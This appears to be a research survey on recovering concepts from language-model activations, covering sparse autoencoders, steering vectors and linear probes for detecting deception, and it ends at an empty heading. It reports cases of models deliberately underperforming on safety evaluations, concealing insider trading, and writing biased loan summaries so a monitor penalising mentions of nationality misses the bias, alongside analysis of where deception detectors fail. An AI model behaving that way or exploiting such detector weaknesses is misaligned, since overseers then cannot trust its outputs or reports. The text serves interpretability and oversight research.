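A researcher who studies a single trained network already has its coordinates, so there is no unknown matrix M to recover. The theorems still help predict what those coordinates will be like. If a concept affects the next token and is linearly readable in one model, it should be linearly readable in others that make the same predictions. If Liu and colleagues' approximation holds, linear probes can also read the network's evidence about concepts. Both are reasons to try a linear probe before a more complicated one.

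Mixtures of concepts are as linearly readable as the concepts themselves, and the softmax gives no basis for choosing a probe for deception over a probe for a mixture of deception and role-play. Retraining the network would not reveal that a probe reads the mixture instead of deception, because the linear map that converts one probe for use in the new model also converts the other. If an activation represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and those concepts vary freely, no set of linear probes can read all of them exactly.

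The network's predictions contain information about the difference between deception and role-play, since the two lead to different continuations. To use this information, the researcher has to specify which continuations count as evidence of deception, or supply texts that vary in deception but not in role-play.

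## Experiments in which the true concepts are known

Nobody knows which direction represents deception in a language model, so researchers test recovery methods on systems whose concepts they set themselves. They usually generate data that satisfies the method's assumptions, which checks the mathematics but gives little evidence about how the method will perform on other data.

### A light tunnel with five known inputs

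*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) used a real optical experiment. A chamber contains a coloured lamp, two rotating polarizing filters and a camera behind them. A computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. These five inputs are the true latent variables, and the images and several sensor readings are the observed data. The images contain the information needed to recover the inputs, since a small network trained on 5,000 labelled images predicted them for new images with an R² of 0.976.

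The researchers chose how the inputs varied, so they could satisfy each method's assumptions about the latent variables, and only the mixing function came from the real world.

They first tried the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, whose theorem requires an intervention on every variable. With 10,000 baseline images and 10,000 from each of five interventions, the method reached an MCC of only 0.285. Five training runs also produced very different causal graphs. The MCC was 0.891 on a synthetic copy of the experiment, in which a small neural network generated noise-free images from the same inputs.

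Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise. The real lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, and the strength of the noise in the images depends on the filter angles. The theory covers images that the latent variables determine exactly. It might extend to additive noise, but this noise is not additive. Text has a similar problem, since the same intention can be worded in many ways.

Two other methods did about as badly on the synthetic copy as on the real data, so noise cannot be the main reason they failed. One is designed to recover the latent variables that two sets of measurements share. It recovered the three colours fairly well from the images and some light sensors. It failed to recover a filter's angle from the images and an almost perfect reading of that angle, even though the same image network reached an R² of 0.993 on the angles when trained with labels.

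The other method, CITRIS, tracks the inputs over time and is given a record of which ones the experimenters intervened on at each step. The average R² between each input and the learned variables assigned to it was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on the copy. Gamella and colleagues left out a step that the method's creators used to choose among trained models, because it requires the true inputs. For these two methods, they could not determine how much of the failure came from wrong assumptions and how much from poor optimization.

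### High R² with low MCC

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger benchmark built from realistic computer-generated images and videos. The table gives averages over three scenes of simple physical processes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder on a spring, and light entering a liquid.

| Method | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.97 | 0.43 |
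| Sufficient change | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Multiview | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.32 | 0.26 |

R² measures how well all the learned variables together predict the true ones. MCC matches each true variable with a single learned variable. Suppose there are four uncorrelated concepts with variance 1, and the learned variables are

The four combinations are ½(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄), ½(c₁ + c₂ − c₃ − c₄), ½(c₁ − c₂ + c₃ − c₄) and ½(c₁ − c₂ − c₃ + c₄).

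This map is invertible, so R² is 1. But every learned variable has a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 with every concept, so the MCC is 0.5. The representation keeps the information about each concept but doesn't isolate any concept in a single variable, as in the earlier sum-and-difference example.

The gap could also have causes other than mixing. If a learned variable is a strongly curved function of one concept, its correlation with that concept is below 1, but R² can allow for the curve. The physics of the scenes also makes a high R² easier to reach. In the light scene, the angle of the incoming ray and the refractive index of the liquid determine the angle of the outgoing ray, so two variables are enough to predict all three.

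Chen and colleagues did not design these scenes to satisfy the methods' assumptions. They describe the multiview and contrastive methods as suited to recovering blocks of variables rather than single variables. The contrastive method is again the one from Buchholz and colleagues, whose theorem guarantees recovery of single variables only with suitable interventions. The sufficient-change method, like iVAE, relies on differences between datasets. Its theory required more than the four views of each scene that it was given, and its MCC clearly improved on a new version of the spring scene with enough views.

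Wrong dataset labels hurt performance more than having too few datasets. In a test on images of people, assigning images to the wrong scene gave the sufficient-change method an R² of −6.8, far worse than always predicting the average. Chen and colleagues tested iVAE itself on the video scenes, where its MCC was about 0.19.

### Four concepts in generated sentences

Mueller and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences with four labelled concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). For instance, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

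Adding extra positive sentences about science to the training data raised the correlation between "positive" and "science". The concepts were always uncorrelated in the test data, so a probe or feature that relied on the correlate would score worse. Von Klinski and colleagues used the same idea by putting both true and false answers under one role-play instruction.

Mueller and colleagues used activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained linear probes and several kinds of SAE on a middle layer, and SSAEs on the final layer. For each of the 11 concept values, such as "past" or "fantasy", they chose the feature that correlated best with it on the training data, then measured that feature's correlation with it on the test data.

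Probes did best by a wide margin until the correlation reached 0.9. Their scores were steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and dropped sharply at 0.9. SSAEs and TopK SAEs were generally the best of the unsupervised methods. SAEs that other researchers had trained on large general corpora did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences. In a second experiment, which tied past tense to passive voice, the general SAEs were much better at finding past tense, especially in Gemma.

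Mueller and colleagues conclude that, with the best architecture, correlates may not be a concern unless the correlation is nearly complete. This may be true for concepts as easy to detect as these, since particular words express each concept and probes trained without the added correlation identified every concept value almost perfectly. The data are therefore close to the noise-free version of the running example, in which a probe gives no weight to a correlate. In the noisy version, a correlation of 0.5 is enough for the probe to give the role-play axis 29% as much weight as the deception axis.

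No SAE came close to a perfect MCC. To find out why, Mueller and colleagues measured disentanglement, which is high if each feature helps to predict only one concept, and completeness, which is high if one feature is enough to predict each concept. The SAEs scored high on disentanglement and low on completeness. Probes limited to a set number of features typically needed about ten to approach their best performance, even for concepts as simple as tense. Probes on basic SAEs with an L1 penalty were still improving at 50. This resembles feature splitting, and it means that a feature can be specific to a concept and still miss much of it.

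### Steering one feature moves other concepts

Since most features seemed to track one concept, Mueller and colleagues expected steering a feature to change only that concept. They set the best feature for each concept value to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used separate probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed.

Their selectivity score is the size of the effect on the target value divided by the sum of the sizes of the effects on all values of the other three concepts. The table gives the average over features, with the best feature in parentheses.

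| SAE | Training correlation | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| L1 penalty | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

A perfectly selective feature would have an infinite score, because the denominator would be zero. For a positive-sentiment feature, the denominator is the sum of the side effects on eight unrelated values. If the feature's selectivity is 0.45, that sum is 2.2 times the intended effect, so each unrelated value moves by an average of 28% as much as the target.

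Raising the training correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 did not consistently lower selectivity, and in several cases raised it. Correlation in the SAE's training data therefore can't be the main source of the side effects. Earlier work had found that the features that best detect a concept in a text differ from those that control it in the output, which might explain the side effects. But when Mueller and colleagues chose features by their estimated influence on the output instead, steering had larger effects and selectivity fell slightly. They steered only with SAE features, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe's direction or a difference of means would have been more selective.

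They also tested whether the effects of two features add up. They steered with each feature separately, summed the two effects, and compared the sum with the effect of steering with both at once. The R² between the summed and actual effects was at least 0.98 in every case.

Steering vectors can have additive effects without being selective. Suppose a₁ raises deception by 1 and a₂ raises role-play by 1. If one steering vector is a₁ + 0.8a₂ and another is a₂, using both raises deception by 1 and role-play by 1.8, which is the sum of their separate effects. Yet the first vector is not selective, because it raises both concepts. Additivity helps predict what a combination of vectors will do, but it is no evidence that either vector isolates a concept. For the SSAEs, additivity should also be nearly automatic, because the steering was applied in the final layer and a linear probe measured its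 effects there. Additivity is more informative for the other SAEs, whose effects had to pass through several nonlinear layers.

### The shift autoencoder at a correlation of 1.0

Mueller and colleagues report that the SSAE's MCC stayed level even when the training correlation reached 1.0, and that this agrees with the method's theory. This seems impossible because, as they note, no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions.

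The likely explanation is that the experiment tied only one value of each concept. Even if every science sentence was positive and every positive sentence was about science, sentiment could still change between neutral and negative, and domain could change among news, fantasy and other. The SSAE learned from random pairs of sentences, so some pairs changed sentiment but not domain, and others changed domain but not sentiment. The SSAE theorem requires pairs of this kind, so the data need not have violated that condition. (The concepts took only a few values each, which does violate the theorem's continuity condition.)

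The pairs that change from neutral to negative sentiment could also reveal the direction of positive sentiment. They are enough to find it if a model represents sentiment on a single axis from negative through neutral to positive.

The correlation between science and positive sentiment may not have been perfect either. Mueller and colleagues describe sentiment as evenly distributed in the other domains, so some positive sentences were not about science. If science made up a quarter of the sentences and was always positive, the correlation would be only 0.58. But they also say they chose the closest available match to each target correlation, so the correlation in the actual dataset may have been higher.

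In either case, the result does not apply to a dataset in which deception and role-play are each present or absent and always change together. The ordinary SAEs trained at this setting also gave less encouraging results, since steering with them tended to change several concepts in the generated text at once when Mueller and colleagues tried it.

### When the scores mislead

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores used to evaluate representation-learning methods. They constructed representations with a known relationship to the true variables, so any misleading result came from the score, not from training. Of the 62 papers they reviewed on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA, 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), more than on any other score.

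Correlation between concepts can make a mixed representation look separated. Take the learned variables c₁ + ½c₂ and ½c₁ + c₂, and let ρ be the correlation between the two concepts. The formula that Joshi, Saulus and colleagues derive gives an MCC of

(1 + ½ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ).

The correlation between a learned variable and its true concept is 0.89 when the concepts are uncorrelated, 0.98 when the concepts' correlation ρ is 0.8, and close to 1 when ρ is close to 1, even though the learned variables contain the same mixture throughout. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on uncorrelated concepts.

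Even random numbers can get a high MCC, because the score uses the best match among many candidates. In one test, pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many learned variables as samples. With m variables and n samples, the best match for a concept has a chance correlation of roughly √(2 ln m / n). Joshi, Saulus and colleagues give a value of 0.48 from this formula for the noise test, which corresponds to ten variables and only 20 samples. They advise against trusting MCC whenever m is more than a tenth of n, but by their own formula the number of samples matters much more than this ratio. With 4,096 variables, the formula gives 0.58 for 50 samples but only 0.13 for 1,000.

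A feature could closely match a concept by luck on a small set of deceptive texts. Choosing the feature on one dataset and scoring it on another, as Mueller and colleagues did, removes most of the advantage from luck. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues also recommend reporting the score of a random representation of the same size.

MCC can also be high when a representation has lost concepts. A representation that keeps just one of ten variables scores a perfect 1 if the average covers only the matched pairs. Averaging over every true concept prevents this.

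The opposite error occurs when several learned variables together encode one concept. For example, a representation could store an angle as its sine and cosine, which together determine it. MCC counts only the better match of the two, and was about 0.85 in the experiments. When each true variable was spread over ten learned ones, the score fell to about 0.65, although no information was lost. The SAEs that spread a concept over about ten features may have scored lower for the same reason.

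Disentanglement, the score behind the finding that most SAE features track one concept, can rise simply because there are more learned variables. For purely linear mixtures, it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of learned variables grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of true ones. Mueller and colleagues' SAEs had far more features than there were concepts, so their high disentanglement could be partly an artefact. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues did not study yes-or-no or categorical variables, so the size of any such effect is unknown. The steering results are a useful check because they do not depend on this score.

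Joshi, Saulus and colleagues recommend R² for correlated concepts, and they found that the correlation did not raise the R² of mixed representations. But a representation that mixes concepts can still have a perfect R², so R² can't replace a test set in which the concepts vary independently.

### From tense and sentiment to deception

Gamella and colleagues argue that only failure on their benchmark is informative, because a method that cannot recover five inputs from a simple, controlled system will probably fail on more complicated ones, while success does not guarantee success elsewhere. The failure is evidence against the method as implemented, but not against its theorem. Nor is it evidence against every way of finding a concept, since supervised networks recovered the true variables from the same images.

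If steering a feature for tense or voice also changes unrelated concepts in generated sentences, which are an easy setting, researchers should measure the side effects of a deception feature before assuming that it is more selective. But the good performance of probes on tense and sentiment is weak evidence about deception probes. Each generated sentence is produced by a grammar that sets the concepts first and then the words that express them, so the labels are correct and the evidence is always in the text. Whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and intends, so the same words could be a lie, an honest mistake or a line in a play.

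Mueller and colleagues also correlated only one known pair of values at a time. Deceptive and honest texts may differ in role-play, instructions, length and tone at once, and researchers may not have thought of every difference. Researchers using a grammar can break a correlation simply by generating more negative sentences about science. To break the correlation between deception and role-play, they have to produce honest role-play and lies told without a persona, and correctly label each text as honest or deceptive.

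## What steering experiments can show about a concept's direction

A vector that makes a model's answers more deceptive when added to its activations may not be the model's representation of deception. In the experiments with generated sentences, steering one concept's feature also changed other concepts. Very different vectors can also have the same effect on the output.

### Directions that do not affect the output

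Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from a linear approximation. Suppose that a researcher adds αv to the activation for a text x. If α is small, the logits (the scores that the network turns into next-token probabilities) are approximately

o(x) + αJ(x)v,

where o(x) is the vector of logits without steering and J(x) is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the activation. If some vector v₀ satisfies J(x)v₀ = 0, then

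J(x)(v + βv₀) = J(x)v

for any number β. Infinitely many vectors therefore change the output in the same way, and further tests of behaviour cannot single out one of them.

For example, suppose an activation has one coordinate for deception, one for role-play, and one for whether an earlier paragraph was in French, which no longer affects the reply. Steering with (1, 0, 0) and steering with (1, 0, 5) have the same effect. But when used as probes, the first vector measures deception and the second mostly measures whether the earlier paragraph was in French. This ambiguity is harmless if the goal is only to change the model's behaviour, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the steering vector as a detector.

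Steering can reveal contamination by a correlate such as role-play. Role-play affects the output, so a researcher who measures both role-play and deception can tell a₁ + 0.8a₂ from a₁.

The argument also has limits. The approximation is exact only in a network made of linear pieces, and only while the steered activation stays within one piece. Otherwise the error grows with α². J(x) differs between texts, so v₀ has to satisfy the equation for all of them at once. The vocabulary is much larger than the activation, so J(x) has far more rows than columns and there may be no such v₀. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that the matrix's effective rank is low, but a low effective rank makes the effect of some directions small rather than zero, and a large enough β can make a small effect matter. A direction that leaves the next token unchanged may still influence later ones.

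To estimate how many directions are inert, they collected activations from 200 prompts, counted the directions in which the activations varied more than minimally, and treated the rest as inert. They counted 57 to 63 such directions among Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 116 to 139 among Qwen's 2,048. But the count measures where activations vary, not which changes affect the output, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the connection. Activations from 200 prompts cannot vary in more than 200 directions, so the method would have classified at least 95% of Llama's activation space as inert regardless of its effect on the output.

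Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured sensitivity directly from derivatives in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For a typical text, the output was sensitive to an effective number of only 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model. This supports the idea that most directions matter little for any one text. However, the sensitive directions changed from text to text, so a direction that has no effect in one context may have a large effect in another. The effective number (the square of the summed sensitivities divided by the sum of their squares) can also be low when every direction has some effect. For example, it is about 29 when 20 directions have sensitivity 1 and 4,000 have sensitivity 0.001.

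### The tests on Llama and Qwen

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference of means v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a request for an accurate summary of an event paired with a request for made-up details about it. They steered at the middle layer and scored the outputs with pretrained classifiers. Then they steered with v + u, where u was a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to v.

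They report Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible. Across five traits and ten random vectors, it averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the effect sizes for the difference between them were all below 0.27.

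We would also expect these results if steering barely changed the scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but they give no effect size comparing steering with no steering, only a plot of trait scores at five strengths, starting from zero. The result for principal components adds to the doubt, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and, to first order, reversing a vector reverses its effect. Unless someone chose the signs by their effects, it would be surprising for ten principal components to match ten strong steering vectors.

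The result also depends on the length of the added vector u relative to v. The length of u was 1, but the paper does not give the length of v. If v had length 10, v and v + u would be about 6 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.995), and the test would have compared two nearly identical vectors. If v had length 1, they would be 45 degrees apart.

A separate test on next-token logits did include the unsteered model, and it used added vectors of the same length as v. These moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as v did, so they did affect the output.

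Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that adding a perpendicular vector changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector did. But replacing v is a bigger change. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to v, so replacing v with one of equal length moves the activations about √2 times as far as adding a perpendicular vector of that length. If the network were equally sensitive to every direction, the ratio would therefore be about 1/√2, or 0.71. Qwen's ratios were close to this, at 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which makes sense if v itself had a larger effect than a random vector.

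Some of the evidence also points the other way. On prompts similar to those that had produced v, the effect size (Cohen's d) for adding a perpendicular vector reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to greater variance in the classifier scores for these traits. But Cohen's d already divides by the spread of the scores, so a wider spread alone should lower it. The algebra doesn't depend on these experiments, but they leave open how different two equivalent steering vectors can be in practice.

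### What activations add

The paper's formal definition of equivalence covers everything a researcher can observe, which in its setting includes the activations at one layer, but the equation that follows compares only outputs. Activations do constrain the direction. If a counterfactual pair differs only in deception, its activations differ by a multiple of a₁, not of a₁ + v₀, even if no output could distinguish the two vectors. The null-space argument therefore does not undermine the theorems about such pairs or about sparse shifts, but it does undermine the inference from "this vector changes the behaviour" to "this vector is the concept".

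### Detectors that do not steer

A direction can also detect a concept almost perfectly but have little effect on behaviour. In Sadeghi and Becker's comparison, the best truthfulness probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. At the same level of disturbance to unrelated text, steering with these probes shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this exception largely to having used different texts for probing and steering.

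Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the small model Gemma 2-2B about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear probe separated these questions perfectly from questions about real things. But when they steered the model by adding the difference of means between the two sets, it refused less often and made up more answers. They also measured an angle of about 83 degrees between a direction that detected invented names and one that produced refusals. Two excellent detectors were also about 83 degrees apart, however, and Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle does not predict whether a direction can steer. For a simpler behaviour, whether the model wraps its output in code formatting, a single vector could both detect the behaviour and control it.

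Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to steer deception itself. Using Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nyoma averaged the difference between activations for lies and for honest answers to the same questions, then added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it answered eight questions it normally gets right. None of the answers became a plausible lie, and subtracting the vector from deceptive runs never restored the truth. Counting any answer without the correct word as a success gave eight out of eight, but those answers included "Harmony" in place of Mercury and "Snowfall" in place of Everest. At moderate strengths, the model's answers expressed uncertainty.

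Nyoma concludes that deception is readable but not writable, and contrasts the failure to steer with an average AUROC of 0.93 for detection. However, the detection probes and the steering vector were built differently. The probes were trained on one model family and tested on another, and their inputs were each activation's cosine similarities to 48 reference prompts. The steering vector was an ordinary difference of means in a single model.

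The lies used to build that vector came from prompts that set up a fiction game, so it probably represented fiction as well as deception, which is consistent with the storybook answers. But a vector from a bluffing game with no fictional setting did no better. Eight questions is also a small sample. If steering worked 31% of the time, it would still fail on all eight about one time in twenty. Nyoma did have modest success with GPT-2 small after fine-tuning it to lie in response to a trigger. Steering toward honesty raised the number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20, averaged over three training seeds.

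### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva offer an explanation for why good detectors often steer badly. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by q, the total probability of the tokens associated with it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let r be a list with a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other token. To first order, adding v changes q by the covariance between r and Jv, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

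change in q ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv).

The first factor, capacity, is how much v changes the logits. The second, responsiveness, depends only on the context. It equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and 0.03 when q is 0.001. With the other factors equal, the same vector therefore has about 16 times as much effect in the first case, where the concept is already plausible. The third factor, alignment, is how well the logit changes favour the concept's tokens over others.

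Shafran and Geva tested steering with differences of means for 50 concepts. Compared with cases where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high, low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, a vector could suppress its own concept. The best direction for promoting a concept also depended on the text. For most models, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts had an average cosine similarity below 0.2.

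Shafran and Geva found that as long as steered text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. A failed steering experiment is therefore weak evidence that a direction does not represent the concept. In Nyoma's experiment, for instance, the model may have given every plausible false answer too little probability for moderate steering to produce it.

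They also used capacity to build better steering vectors, by training probes restricted to the 128 directions with the most influence on the output. This raised the median steering score by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restriction removes directions that have little effect on the output, but it would not remove role-play from a deception probe, because role-play also strongly affects the output. The method also requires a list of tokens that express the concept. Deception has no such list, just as it has no suitable word pairs.

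### Testing whether a vector is selective

A good steering experiment shows that a particular vector, at a particular strength and on particular texts, changes a behaviour more than a random vector does. The comparison with random vectors is essential. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown" on questions they had answered wrongly but could sometimes answer correctly. The answers became correct in 11%, 3% and 3% of cases, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for random vectors with the same side effects, so steering beat the random vectors in only one model. By contrast, on questions where the models were uncertain and never correct, steering raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points, while random vectors raised it by 1 to 9.

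Even a large effect on deception would not show that the vector changes only deception. A vector that also makes the model adopt personas, such as a₁ + 0.8a₂, would pass any test that measures only deception. Similarly, better scores on TruthfulQA could come from greater caution instead of greater truthfulness. To test for selectivity, researchers have to measure the correlates too, in situations where they can change separately from deception. For example, they could steer a model while it tells a story, where it can adopt a persona without deceiving anyone, and while it answers factual questions, where it can lie without adopting a persona. If the vector makes the model adopt personas in either setting, it is not selective for deception.

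Two simpler checks are not enough. The first limits how much steering changes the model's predictions on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did with sentences from Wikipedia. This prevents a vector from winning just because it disturbs the model more, but they note that vectors that disturb the model equally on neutral text may not do so elsewhere. A tendency to role-play might hardly show up in encyclopedia sentences. The second check makes the vector perpendicular to a known role-play direction. But Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that intervening on one direction can still affect another perpendicular to it, because later layers may combine them.

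Any direct test of selectivity also requires measuring deception and role-play separately in the steered answers. If this is done with a probe whose training data mixed the two, the effect could look purely deceptive when the vector had mostly made the model play a character.

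## How deception detectors respond to the correlates of deception

A deception probe learns from texts labelled deceptive or honest. What it detects depends on what those labels mean and on what else differs between the two groups.

### What a deception label marks

Lying is traditionally defined as telling another person something you believe to be false, with the intention that they believe it. EleutherAI, a group that researches open language models, discusses this definition in a retrospective on Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest from July 2026.

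Saying something false and trying to mislead do not always occur together. In one of EleutherAI's examples, someone says "Great weather today" in heavy rain, without believing it or trying to mislead anyone. In another, a model explains that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer for the sake of the exercise, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg.

Speakers can also mislead without stating anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) tested three open models and found that some did this reliably, particularly after seeing a few examples. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements were significantly worse at detecting such misleading statements than at detecting lies.

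Researchers have to choose what to label. Liars' Bench, a collection of datasets that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, whatever the model's aim. Smith and colleagues focus instead on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome.

Whichever definition they use, other things tend to vary with the label. The table covers some common datasets, as described in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026).

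| Dataset | What makes an example deceptive | What may come with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | The prompt asks for deception; the answer is the same true fact | Wording of the instruction |
| AI Liar | The prompt describes a situation in which the answer is a lie; the answer is the same | Content of the prompt |
| Roleplaying | A character with a motive to lie does so | False content; serving the character's goal |
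| Convincing Game | The model claims to be something it is not, such as human | Instruction to persuade |
| Gender Secret | The model denies knowing the user's gender | Denial of knowledge |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a question about a hazardous topic | Harmful context; false content |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | The model denies knowing how to do something hazardous | Denial of knowledge; harmful context |

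Who wrote an answer can also correlate with deception. If researchers write the false answers themselves, the model might have been unlikely to produce them, so a probe could detect unexpected text instead of lies.

### The shortage of clear examples

Smith and colleagues give three reasons why researchers lack clear examples of strategic deception.

Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect causes false beliefs in predators without trying to, whereas a poker player bluffs in order to mislead an opponent. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the insect. Other cases are harder to classify. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model learned to summarize loan applications in a way that favoured certain nationalities. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, so the model described the disfavoured applicants more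 critically. It might have planned to conceal its reasons, or it might only have learned to write harsher summaries for some people. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation and see how the behaviour changed.

Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model's false statement is deceptive. In a prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance, but it also described its ramrod posture and mask of calm, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been playing a part, like an actor who lies on stage, without deceiving anyone.

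Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped its MASK characters when told to stop role-playing. A researcher who compared Gemini's answers as Qwen with its usual ones would label the Qwen answers lies, though Gemini may have been mistaken.

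A single response can raise several of these doubts. When a user asked for a one-letter answer and promised to use the correct one to build a bioweapon, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model was looking for a way to refuse while obeying the one-letter instruction. Because the model explained what it was doing, it probably did not want to fool the user.

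They consider five workarounds, and regard each as useful but insufficient:

- Researchers can detect statements the model believes to be false, and ignore its aims. They still have to establish what it believes.
- They can take labels from the model's written reasoning. This labels any deception the model does not write about as honest.
- They can fine-tune a model to hold a known belief or to lie. They then have to check that the belief took hold and that the lying is more than a reflex.
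- They can study deception that arises in realistic tasks. Such behaviour usually has more possible explanations, not fewer.
- They can hope that detectors trained on simple cases will work on strategic ones. Without examples of strategic deception, nobody can test this.

Some lie detection researchers are more optimistic about the first workaround. They reply that a model's beliefs about many factual statements are measurable, and that it should be possible to detect when a model asserts something it believes to be false. They agree that progress is slow, but consider the problem tractable.

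Detecting known falsehoods instead of deception makes labelling easier, because nobody has to establish a motive. But even a perfect detector of known falsehoods would flag honest role-play and miss someone who misleads with true statements. To separate deception from role-play, a researcher would still need other evidence of the speaker's aim.

### Instructions to deceive

The best-known positive result comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They gave Llama-3.3-70B true facts after a prompt to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. A linear probe learned to use the model's activations on each fact to predict which prompt it had received. They left out the last five tokens of each fact, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely.

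On test sets that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations, the probe had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, the figures Jayabahu cites. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Those ordinary chats were unrelated to deception and rarely contained dishonest instructions or characters with a motive to lie, so the false-alarm rate could be much higher for honest role-play.

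The training labels record which instruction the model received, so a probe might detect the instruction rather than a plan to follow it. Jayabahu tested this by inserting responses that gave no answer, so the model was not lying under either instruction. Probes could still distinguish the two instructions using the activations on these responses. A high score on instruction pairs is therefore not enough to show that a probe detects lying.

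Bajwa and Poesio trained similar probes on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, using 306 facts. The best probe on AI Liar scored 0.992, but none scored above 0.706 on Roleplaying. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive versions of an answer are identical word for word, so the probe must have been using traces of the prompt in the activations. In Roleplaying, both versions have the same prompt and only the answer differs, so a probe that responded only to the prompt would score 0.5.

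By the same reasoning, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe must have detected more than the prompt in the 70B model, because it scored 0.964 on Roleplaying. Bajwa and Poesio think scale is the most plausible explanation for the difference. *Did you lie?* (2026) offers some support. It tested four kinds of lie detector, including two activation probes, and found that all four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

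But even in a large model, detectors do worse on lies that the prompt didn't ask for. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a detector on Llama-3.3-70B, but only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses in the test came from prompts without an added instruction to deceive. For these 122, a comparison of paired responses gave AUROCs of 0.72 for a detector trained on the model's own responses and 0.53 for one trained on other text. AUROCs on instructed deception were between 0.90 and 1.00.

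The overall score hardly reflects this failure, because a detector that ranked every instructed lie correctly and guessed on the other 122 lies would still have an AUROC of 0.98. The gap between instructed and spontaneous lies suggests that the detectors relied heavily on something that accompanies the instruction. Spontaneous lies may also be subtler or less often deliberate, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap.

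### Matching the probe to the kind of deception

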